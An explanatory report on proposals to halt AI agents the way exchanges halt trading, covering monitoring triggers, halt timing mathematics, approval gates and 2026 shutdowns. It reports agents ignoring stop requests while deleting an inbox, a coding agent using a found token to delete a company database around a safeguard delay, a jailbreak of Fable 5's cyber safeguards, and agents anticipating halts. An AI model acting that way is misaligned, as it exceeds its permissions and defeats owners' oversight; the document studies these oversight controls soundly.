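On 3 November 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that registered US exchanges could also begin trading perpetual futures on the shares of individual companies, according to NewsBTC's *CFTC Says US-Regulated Exchanges Can Begin Trading Individual-Stock Perpetual Futures*. Khasawneh (2026) reports in *Cboe backs CMA challenge to CFTC perp oversight* that Cboe, a large US exchange operator, has backed a lawsuit challenging the CFTC's authority over perpetual futures.

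If such a contract keeps trading while the share is paused, dealers in the contract will have no share price to follow and no shares to hedge with, much like the spot dealers in sterling. US exchanges could avoid this by pausing the contract whenever the share is paused, but they could not pause a similar contract on an exchange abroad.

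## Proposals to halt AI agents the way exchanges halt trading

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has compared battlefields with stock markets since at least 2018. Militaries were building drones, missiles and cyberweapons that react faster than people. He feared that interactions between opposing machines could start a "flash war", much as trading programs had produced flash crashes. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he noted that regulators had circuit breakers to halt trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, but that battlefields had nothing similar.

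Others have since proposed circuit breakers for AI agents that shop, trade or do office work. These agents pose the same difficulty as Scharre's drones, because they have many owners and nobody controls the environment where they interact.

### A battlefield has no operator

Air and missile defence systems have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because a crew can't react to several incoming missiles at once. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he could imagine fighting at that speed spreading over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along a whole front. Commanders could change the general plan but not step in during the fighting, like coaches on the sidelines. A side that slowed its machines so that people could decide might lose to one that did not. Scharre sees no good way to stop such a fight.

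An exchange can halt everyone trading on it through its matching engine, but in a war each side can halt only its own weapons. The US military did this in 2003, when it in effect took its Patriot air defence system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq after the system had shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre, who works at the Washington think tank CNAS, recalls the episode in its *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). When the New York exchange went into slow mode in 2010, other exchanges traded around it, and an enemy would deliberately exploit a one-sided halt in the same way.

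According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely but circuit breakers are vital. However, Scharre does not yet see a good method for stopping the weapons this way.

Militaries can at least build limits into a weapon before they release it. Scharre compares two cyberweapons that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet infected computers in 150 countries in 2010, but its safeguards kept it from causing collateral damage. NotPetya had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage in 2017. Stuxnet's safeguards worked without anyone ordering it to stop, but only because its makers wanted to limit it.

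Kyle Brown, a US Army officer, and two co-authors want a treaty to make every military build in the same stop. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* they propose the following:

1. Governments define an "escalation metric", which could combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
2. An arms treaty requires a circuit breaker based on this metric in all military AI systems, including those that only advise commanders.
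3. If the metric rises too fast, the systems on all sides temporarily pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance continues, so that commanders can see what is happening.

An aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. Brown and his co-authors reply that the metric should also count subtler forms of aggression, and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. They accept that a defender may lose some ground, but consider this better than letting a skirmish turn into a wider war.

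Two other problems seem harder. The metric's quantities change over hours or days, while Brown and his co-authors worry about systems that react in fractions of a second. Two drone fleets could destroy each other without opening a new front or using a new kind of weapon. The treaty would also be difficult to enforce. Brown and his co-authors cite the success of the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Its inspectors can look for stockpiles and factories, but an army could remove a circuit breaker with a software update that no outsider would see.

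### What the proposals for AI agents would stop

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the idea for financial markets in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She was concerned that AI agents might all respond to the same event in a similar way and so make a bad day in the markets worse. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes agents herd. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown".

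There may be time for research to answer this question. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though she warned that this could change quickly. Five months later, traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them employed for a while.

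The most detailed design comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen if many agents of limited ability hire one another and together can do everything a person can. They propose that such agents deal with each other inside a controlled market, whose operator could slow or halt them in stages. The mildest stage raises the cost of each transaction or limits how many requests an agent may send. The last stage pauses all "non-essential" agents in the market.

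A higher fee affects fast agents far more than slow ones. Suppose a request from one agent to another normally costs a hundredth of a cent, and the operator raises the fee to one cent. An agent that needs 50 requests to plan a holiday now pays 50 cents. An agent that sends a million requests an hour pays $10,000 an hour instead of $100, so its owner has good reason to check what it is doing.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) covers agents that already deal with other companies' agents. The framework, written for the Australian government's industry department, lists possible controls without recommending a policy. In one of its examples, many households use AI agents to find the cheapest of a few energy suppliers. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The supplier responds to the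 rush by raising its price, so all the agents leave for the next supplier, which then does the same.

Reid and colleagues describe two controls for such a marketplace. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction gives suppliers and regulators time to respond. If that isn't enough, a monitoring system looks for many agents acting alike and triggers tiered limits or pauses. They also suggest that each organisation set hard limits on how often its own agents act, how much they use resources in total and how much they use software tools.

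The delay could backfire. If agents choose a supplier on Monday and the switch takes effect on Wednesday, the price may have changed by then, which could lead them all to switch again. Traders can cancel their orders during a trading pause, and agents would probably need to be able to cancel a pending switch.

Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs and then at Google Cloud, wants AI agents to have checks similar to those used in high-frequency trading. In Alice's podcast interview *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, he says that banks have always surrounded their trading algorithms with independent checks "like circuit breakers", which detect when an algorithm is going wrong and block it. He argues that agents need such checks because a model may answer the same question differently each time, while payments and medical transactions need fixed rules.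 He would put the checks outside the model, in the systems agents act on, so that they also cover agents bought from other companies.

Venables now invests in security start-ups, some of which may sell such checks. Knight's losses in 2012 still support his argument, because the firm had no check after its faulty router. The checks he describes are closer to the controls that a broker must apply to its own orders than to a market-wide halt.

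| Proposal | What would stop | Trigger | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law | Offensive action by military AI on all sides | An escalation metric that rises too fast | Temporary | Left open |
| Breeden | Trading in a whole market | A meltdown caused by faulty AI models | Left open | Left open |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Particular agents or parts of the market, then all non-essential agents | A jump in transactions, in one group's hold on resources or in the creation of new tools | As long as the analysis takes | After someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |
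| Reid and colleagues, for a marketplace | Agents of many organisations | Many agents acting alike, such as switching supplier together | Left open | Left open |
| Reid and colleagues, for a single agent | One organisation's agent | Too many actions or tool uses, or too much spending of resources | Left open | Presumably up to the organisation |
| Venables | One agent's action | A breach of the rules of the system it is using | Left open | Left open |

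None of these proposals is yet as specific as the US plan for single stocks. The plan defines price bands, a 15-second limit state and a five-minute pause precisely enough for a programmer to write them into software.

### Looking for a matching engine

AI agents that trade shares already send their orders through an exchange's matching engine, so today's circuit breakers would halt them too. A new safeguard of the kind Breeden mentioned could react to something other than price, which might be useful because the US single-stock pause never started in Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes. It could also stop only a faulty model's orders, but the exchange would then have to know which model had produced each order. Stopping only the AI traders would also remove any buy orders of theirs, just as the firms' own pauses removed buy orders in 2010.

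Brokers can serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. LexBlog's *Agents at the gate* (2026) explains that since 2026, customers of the US broker Robinhood have been able to connect another company's AI agent to a separate trading account. The agent can trade only within that account. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that Robinhood also offers spending controls and a way to disable the agent instantly. At least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users showed interest in the first month, according to the same article. Robinhood could presumably disconnect all the agents at once, but that would stop only their trading at Robinhood. An agent with access to its owner's e-mail could keep sending messages.

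General-purpose agents don't act through a single point where they can be halted. Someone who asks an agent to organise a conference may give it access to an e-mail account, a company credit card, a booking site and a shared calendar, each run by a different company. Tomašev and colleagues would create such a point by keeping agents in a market separate from the open internet and monitoring every channel in or out. They admit that this conflicts with the purpose of agents, which are valuable for what they do in the real world. Any channel that lets agents do useful work can also let problems spread outside the market.

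Companies would also need a reason to put their agents in such a market. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so unchecked agents outside the market could take their customers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that customers would pay extra for, though they say the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. Meanwhile, agents built with OpenClaw, a free program released in January 2026, already work on the open web, checking people in for flights and managing their accounts.

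Halts could instead act through the services that most agents need:

- **Model providers.** An agent that uses a closed model, meaning one that runs only on its developer's computers, needs an answer from the developer at every step. If the developer stops answering, all agents that depend on the model stop, whoever owns them. This comes closest to a matching engine, but it also stops agents that are working properly, and it does nothing about other models.
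- **Payment systems.** Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides see that an agent is making the purchase. Reid and colleagues also list similar services from Visa and Stripe. A card network could therefore block agents' purchases while people continue to use their cards. It could not stop an agent from deleting files, and it might not recognise an agent that uses its owner's ordinary card number.
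- **Cloud computing.** A company that rents out computers can switch them off regardless of which model runs on them. But it would first have to find out which of its customers' machines run agents, and it has no control over an agent on somebody's own computer.

Each of these could stop a large share of agents, though a partial halt has its own risks. CME's halt of sterling futures in 2016 may have driven away spot-market dealers who relied on the exchange's prices. If card networks blocked all agents' purchases, an agent that had just cancelled a hotel booking might be unable to pay for the new one. Tomašev and colleagues want halts to keep track of tasks that an agent has passed to others. This would help only in a market where somebody can see all of those tasks.

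### What to measure instead of a price

A share has one public price, and a fall of 10 percent within a minute is unusual for almost any company. But no single number shows whether an AI agent is working properly, because its tasks may be as different as booking flights and rewriting a program.

The proposals therefore mostly rely on measuring activity, which works well for some failures. Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. A limit of, say, 20 deletions a minute, enforced by the e-mail service, would probably have halted the agent early. Her requests failed because they relied on the agent to obey, which is a good argument for Venables's outside checks.

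Measures of each agent's activity miss harmful acts that an agent performs only once, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. They also miss problems that many agents cause together. Suppose 200,000 households' agents each switch energy supplier once in the same hour. Limits on individual agents will not stop them, because no agent has done anything unusual, but a count of agents switching at the same time will jump sharply.

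But that jump doesn't prove anything is wrong. If the cheaper supplier can serve 200,000 more households at its new price, the agents have done what their owners wanted, and a halt would only protect the more expensive suppliers. Likewise, a company's stock may fall 10 percent for good reason.

A good trigger is easier to find when the task is narrow. At Knight, comparing the router's orders with customers' orders would have revealed the fault within seconds. A company whose agent handles refunds can likewise compare the refunds with the goods customers have returned. No such comparison exists for an agent that accepts any task, but the company might still be able to check each of the agent's tools separately, with one limit for payments and another for deletions.

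Somebody also has to choose the thresholds, a task Reid and colleagues call "non-trivial". Exchanges had decades of price records and still set thresholds that halted trading too early in 1997 and made matters worse in China in 2016. Records of how large numbers of AI agents behave together go back only a year or two, and the agents change with each new model.

Any automatic trigger also depends on accurate data. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have accounted for either reason. A circuit breaker is safer than an automatic response in that a false alarm stops weapons instead of launching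 them. But a military that feared false alarms during a real attack would be tempted to disconnect the breaker.

A capable AI agent might change its behaviour if it expected to be halted, just as traders who expect a halt may sell early and help trigger it. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the details of the monitoring secret from the agents, as a few exchanges do with their exact thresholds.

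### Restarting without an auction

In 2010, trading in E-mini futures resumed through an auction after a five-second halt, although nobody knew what had caused the fall in prices and the SEC still wasn't sure two weeks later.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that full operation resume only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. If CME had needed a full explanation before reopening, the E-mini might have stayed shut for weeks. A rough classification, such as a failed data feed or one company's agents stuck in a loop, could be much quicker. Classification would be difficult when thousands of agents from different companies had affected one another and none was clearly at fault.

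A marketplace for agents could hold something like a reopening auction when the trouble concerns prices. In the energy example, the operator could pause all switching for an hour, let suppliers state how many new customers they would take at what price, and then assign customers in one batch. This would probably stop the agents from chasing one supplier after another, without the operator having to investigate any of them. But most of the work agents do has no price at which to restart. If an operator halts software-writing agents for an hour because they are making strange changes, they will probably make more of them afterward unless someone has found the cause.

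There may be pressure to restart before that. Hospitals, shops and banks that rely on agents would lose money or suffer worse harm during a long halt, which is presumably why the most drastic halt in the DeepMind design spares "essential" agents. Tomašev and colleagues do not define "essential". Owners would have an incentive to call their own agents essential, so somebody would have to decide in advance which agents qualify, and the more agents were exempt, the less the halt would stop.

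### Who may halt other people's agents

In the United States, the SEC approves the rules for halting trading, and every exchange must follow them. Breeden and her colleagues have similar powers over British banks, but she pointed out that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thinks it is unrealistic for a person to approve every action an agent takes.

Outside finance, there is usually no regulator with the power to order a halt. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company can halt its own agents. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules that let its operator halt everyone's agents. On the open internet, nobody can enforce a shutdown, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through several marketplaces or software registries. Cybersecurity teams already coordinate their responses to attacks across companies,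 and Reid and colleagues think similar coordination is possible for agents. As of August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together to arrange it.

An authority would also have to know whose agents it was halting. Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their market only if it had a digital identity traceable to a legal owner. No widely trusted issuer of such identities exists for the internet as a whole. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents.

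Models that anyone can download are the hardest to halt, because their developers cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers. Breeden said in June that these models might trail the best closed models by only four to eight months.

A halt that worked only through the developers of closed models would therefore reach the most capable public models but miss others that can do nearly as much. It would be insufficient even if the gap in capability were much larger. The trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than any current AI model, and agents need only be able to compare prices to rush from one energy supplier to another.

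The best reply is to halt an agent's actions at the systems that receive them. A bank's payment system can refuse an agent's payment whether the agent runs on a closed model in a data centre or a downloaded one on a home computer. Venables recommends this approach for a single company. It needs no cooperation from the agent's owner or the model's developer, but the bank must either recognise agents or apply the same limits to people.

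Stopping agents everywhere would require thousands of banks, shops and websites to act on the same signal. The first to act would turn away customers while its competitors stayed open. Reid and colleagues also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt.

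## When a halt can come in time, and when it cannot

An operator who can halt an AI agent still has to do so before the damage is done. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out mathematically when that is possible. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They find that it depends on whether the harm builds up over time or happens in a single act.

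### Harm that builds up

Suppose an agent has begun to misbehave and is drifting towards a limit that its owner doesn't want it to cross. The limit might be the debt in a trading account, or the amount of customer data leaving a company. On average, a halt comes in time if

E[D] + τ < g₀ / ν

Here E[D] is the average time a monitor needs to detect the problem, and τ is the reaction time, from the decision to halt until the agent stops. The distance to the limit when the trouble starts is g₀, and ν is the speed of the drift, so g₀/ν is the time the agent takes to reach the limit.

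In an invented example, a company asks an agent to clear out old files, and the agent starts deleting current ones at 100 a second. The company's recycle bin keeps the last 6,000 deleted files and permanently erases anything older. If the bin is empty at the start, g₀ is 6,000 files and ν is 100 files a second, so the company has 60 seconds to halt the agent before files are permanently erased.

| Response | Detection and reaction | Files deleted by then | Files lost for good |
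|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 10 + 5 seconds | 1,500 | 0 |
| Human review | 5 minutes | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Human review, with the agent limited to 10 deletions a second | 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0 |

The human reviewer might make a better decision than the automatic stop, but most of the files are gone by the time the reviewer decides. Limiting the agent's speed gives the reviewer enough time, though clearing out 30,000 old files then takes 50 minutes instead of five. The extra time for review is a good reason to slow agents down before halting them, as the Google DeepMind design would.

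According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in September 2026. The developer has since removed the post, so the claim is hard to check. If the agent deleted files at an even pace, a stop after 15 seconds would have saved about 41,000 of them. A five-minute review starting at the first deletion would have ended more than three minutes after the last one.

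Nagaraj and Lee's example is a trading agent that will reach its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. A monitor checks it ten times a second and needs about 35 checks to be reasonably sure that the problem is real. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05, so the halt comes in time. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, 35 checks take more than 17 minutes. Their formula shows that the monitor must check this agent at least every 0.57 seconds.

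Fewer checks would be enough if the owner accepted more false alarms. Allowing ten times as many false alarms in the trading example cuts detection time from 3.5 seconds to about 2.3. Whoever sets the trigger has to balance needless halts against late ones, as exchanges do.

Meeting the condition only narrowly is also risky, because real drift is irregular and an agent can reach the limit early. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the chance that this happens. If the limit is 2 away and the trading agent's position also fluctuates moderately at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over one second, a halt after 15 seconds comes too late about one time in three, even though the average time to the limit is 20 seconds. A halt after 10 seconds comes too late 8 percent of the time, and a halt after 3.55 seconds almost never does.

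### A single act that leaves no time

Some harmful acts involve no drift. A single command can delete a database, and an agent cannot call back a payment once the money has gone. Nagaraj and Lee treat such acts as random events that happen at a constant average rate, Λ. The chance of at least one during a time T is

1 − exp(−ΛT)

If Λ is 0.01 a day, there is one such act every 100 days on average. The chance of avoiding disaster is about 99 percent for one day and about 74 percent for 30 days. That leaves a 26 percent chance of disaster within 30 days, matching the formula for ΛT = 0.3.

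According to Nagaraj and Lee, this chance stays the same however many monitors the owner installs, however often they check, and whatever power they have to intervene. A monitor learns of the act only when it happens, and by then it is complete. The timing condition cannot be met because the time available is zero, and detection and reaction always take longer than that.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company's system carried out such commands immediately and offered no way to undo them.

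Railway eventually recovered the data, so whether an act is irreversible can depend on who is trying to reverse it. But neither the agent nor its owner could have restored the data alone, and a halt triggered by the deletion would have been useless.

### The assumption behind the second result

The second result assumes what Nagaraj and Lee call commit exogeneity. The commit is the moment when an act becomes final. They assume that the act takes no time and that its rate depends only on what the agent is able to do, so nothing the operator does while the agent is running can change that rate.

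The result then follows almost immediately, because if nothing changes the rate, nothing can change the chance of disaster. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and call the result a corollary of the assumption. In their simulations, the chance also stayed the same under every kind of monitoring, but the simulations could hardly have shown anything else, because they drew the times of the disasters independently of the monitoring.

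The rate also probably depends on more than an agent's abilities. Two agents with the same access to a database may make mistakes at very different rates because one runs on a more careful model. Better training could therefore lower Λ without taking any ability away. But this isn't an argument for relying on halting, because the training also has to happen before the agent starts work.

### Whether an early halt escapes the result

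If the owner in the example switches the agent off after 10 days instead of 30, ΛT is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is about 10 percent. Switching the agent off sooner is therefore at least one way an operator can make a disaster less likely once the agent is running.

Nagaraj and Lee discuss a version of this objection and reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, so an operator who learns of the act as it happens will always be too late. This is right about a halt triggered by the act itself, but an owner can also halt the agent on a fixed date or at a warning sign. The formula doesn't allow for this because it keeps the same rate for the whole of T, including any time after the agent has been switched off and can no longer delete databases.

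Halting fails by definition if we defend the result by saying that switching an agent off removes all its abilities, which Nagaraj and Lee would call prevention. Every halt that works would then count as prevention.

If the agent is halted on a fixed date, it does only a third of its work, and each day of work is as risky as before. Unlike a trading pause, pausing the agent does no good by itself. If the owner restarts it without changing anything, the chance of disaster over 30 working days is 26 percent again, however many pauses there are in between.

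Halting an agent is more worthwhile when it responds to a warning sign. Nagaraj and Lee mention that the rate may be higher while an agent is misbehaving, but they assume that the operator cannot end the misbehaviour. Suppose Λ is normally 0.01 a day but rises to 0.1 for the last five of the 30 days, because the agent has read a web page containing malicious instructions. The chance of disaster over the 30 days is then 53 percent. If the operator notices after one day and halts the agent for the other four, the chance falls to 30 percent.

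The 25 normal days alone carry a risk of 22 percent, and no halt can reduce it without losing useful work. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore right that watching the agent doesn't help against acts that come without warning.

The numbers in all these examples are made up. Nagaraj and Lee call their figures illustrative and say estimating such rates for real systems is the main open problem. Λ might be far below 0.01 for a typical agent. At 0.0001 a day, one agent has only a 0.3 percent chance of a disaster in 30 days. But if a company runs 1,000 such agents and they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a disaster in those 30 days is 95 percent.

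### Making the act take longer

The result does not hold if an act becomes final only some time after it starts. The timing condition then applies again, with that delay as the time available for a halt.

Railway introduced such an interval after the PocketOS deletion. Data deleted by a direct command now stays recoverable for 48 hours, so that an "overeager agent" cannot destroy it in one step, according to the company's release notes (Railway, 2026). Railway's website already had this delay for customers who deleted data by hand, but Tom's Hardware reports that the agent got around it by sending its command directly.

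Forty-eight hours is usually enough for even a slow human review, but someone still has to check within that time. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening, before anyone is back in the office. A similar interval in share trading let the exchanges cancel trades on the evening of 6 May 2010.

Nagaraj and Lee count delays of this kind as prevention, because the designer has to build them in beforehand. They work best with a halt, though, because if nobody acts during the delay, it only postpones the loss.

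A recovery period cannot help when the harm comes from someone else seeing the information. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for completely undoing an act: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If an agent publishes a customer list, the owner can take the page down, but people who have read it still know what it said. For publications and e-mails, the delay therefore has to come before the agent's message goes out.

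Restoring data can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate changes made after the agent's edit. A method that merged the two versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. The longer an owner takes to notice a mistake, the more legitimate changes are likely to have been made since.

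### What prevention costs

An owner who cannot rely on a halt has a few ways to prevent the harm in advance:

| Measure | Deleting a database | Sending a payment | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the ability | The agent can read data but not delete it | The agent can only draft payments | A person has to do the rest of the job |
| Require approval | A person confirms each deletion | A person confirms each payment | The task waits for every answer |
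| Delay the effect | The data stays recoverable for two days | The bank holds the money for an hour | The agent can continue, but the result comes later |

Removing an ability is the most reliable of these, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. If deletions cause four fifths of the risk in the running example, taking away the agent's power to delete lowers Λ from 0.01 to 0.002 a day, and the chance of disaster over 30 days drops from 26 to about 6 percent. The agent's other work doesn't slow down. Removing the ability to send money works well for a customer service agent that seldom needs it, but it would leave an agent whose whole job is paying invoices with little to do.

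Sometimes an agent can order its work to reduce interruptions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that once an agent has carried out an irreversible act, no improvement in its planning can avoid the consequences. Its remedies include tools with a built-in way to undo or compensate for an act, and plans that leave irreversible steps until late. An agent organising a conference could make all the refundable bookings first and pay the non-refundable deposits at the end. The organiser could then approve all the deposits at once, instead of being interrupted for each.

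The burden of approval depends mostly on how often the agent has to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an e-mail. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The calls came from one company's customers, and Anthropic used its own model to classify them, with little information about what happened afterwards.

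Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools, or 21.5 percent, in their least recoverable class. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because an agent may have a tool that deletes databases and hardly ever use it. The labels are only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, his ratings matched 75, and most of his other ratings were stricter.

They also replayed records of 1,209 harmless test runs to see how often a cautious rule would have required approval. The rule covered irreversible acts and acts that a person could partly put right. It would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or about 217 per 1,000. Based on Anthropic's figure, a rule covering only irreversible acts would probably require about eight approvals per 1,000 calls. If each approval took five minutes, the wait per 1,000 calls would be 40 minutes instead of 18 hours. This comparison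 is rough because the two sets of tasks were different.

In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action by which an attack had succeeded, and the cautious rule would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule that required approval only for changes to data would have caught 18 of these actions. The cautious rule would have caught the other 11 because it also treated visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. Nobody tested whether a person would have refused approval.

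People asked to approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent among very experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still supervising it, but in a different way. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise work that takes a while and can be corrected, but it can't bring back a payment the agent has already sent.

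If the only change to the running example is adding approval, and the reviewer stops nine out of ten disastrous acts, the 30-day risk falls to 3 percent. If a tired reviewer stops only half of them, the risk is 14 percent. An owner might therefore be safer sending the reviewer fewer requests, provided those requests include the most dangerous acts.

Requiring human approval is useful before an irreversible act but harmful before an emergency stop. Nagaraj and Lee point out that human review adds to the reaction time τ. In the recycle bin example, an automatic stop that had to wait five minutes for a manager's permission would come as late as the human review. The owner should let the stop happen first, then ask a person whether to restart.

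An approval rule also fails if the agent can get around it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the password or token needed for an irreversible act in a separate program that the agent cannot control. That program carries out the act only if an approval for that exact act is on record. A broker's last check should likewise come after the software that might send faulty orders. The PocketOS agent could use a token with access to the whole account, so an instruction to seek approval first would have worked only if the agent followed it.

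Bindschaedler and colleagues propose reusing an earlier decision when all relevant circumstances are the same, which would save reviewers some work. This would speed up routine tasks such as publishing the same translated sentence twice. It would do little for unusual acts, which a person must still review, however long that takes.

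## AI services that were halted in 2026

Two government orders halted AI services in 2026. In June, export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models for about two and a half weeks. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides in other states too. In both cases officials decided to act after a particular incident, whereas a circuit breaker trips when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

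### Anthropic's models in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

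The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

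| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| Late on 12 June | Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., so it took about seven hours at most.

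The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it at the time. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

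Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to one of those, much as orders bypassed the New York exchange's slow mode in 2010. The company has an obvious interest in this finding, and its tests covered only what the Amazon report described, not what else Fable 5 might have given an attacker. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought there was a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but they called a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world unprecedented. Commerce had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export.

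To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

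Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls. The classifier is the obvious candidate because it dealt with the reported bypass, but Anthropic says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards considered both extraordinarily strong. If Commerce agreed, the assurances may have mattered more.

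The order seems to have also affected other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It released the model more widely in July, with official approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that such steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic's June statement also supported a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law.

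The government reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for new models in August but had not published it by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Unlike traders, who know that a price move triggers a halt, AI developers have to guess what might trigger the next order.

### Waymo's freeway rides in November

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Another Waymo car had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, according to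 Fortune's November report. The DMV still called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because people work inside such closures.

The order became public only on 17 November. Despite the Technopolis News headline, it applied only in California, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo itself decided to pause freeway rides elsewhere while it evaluated the cars' performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

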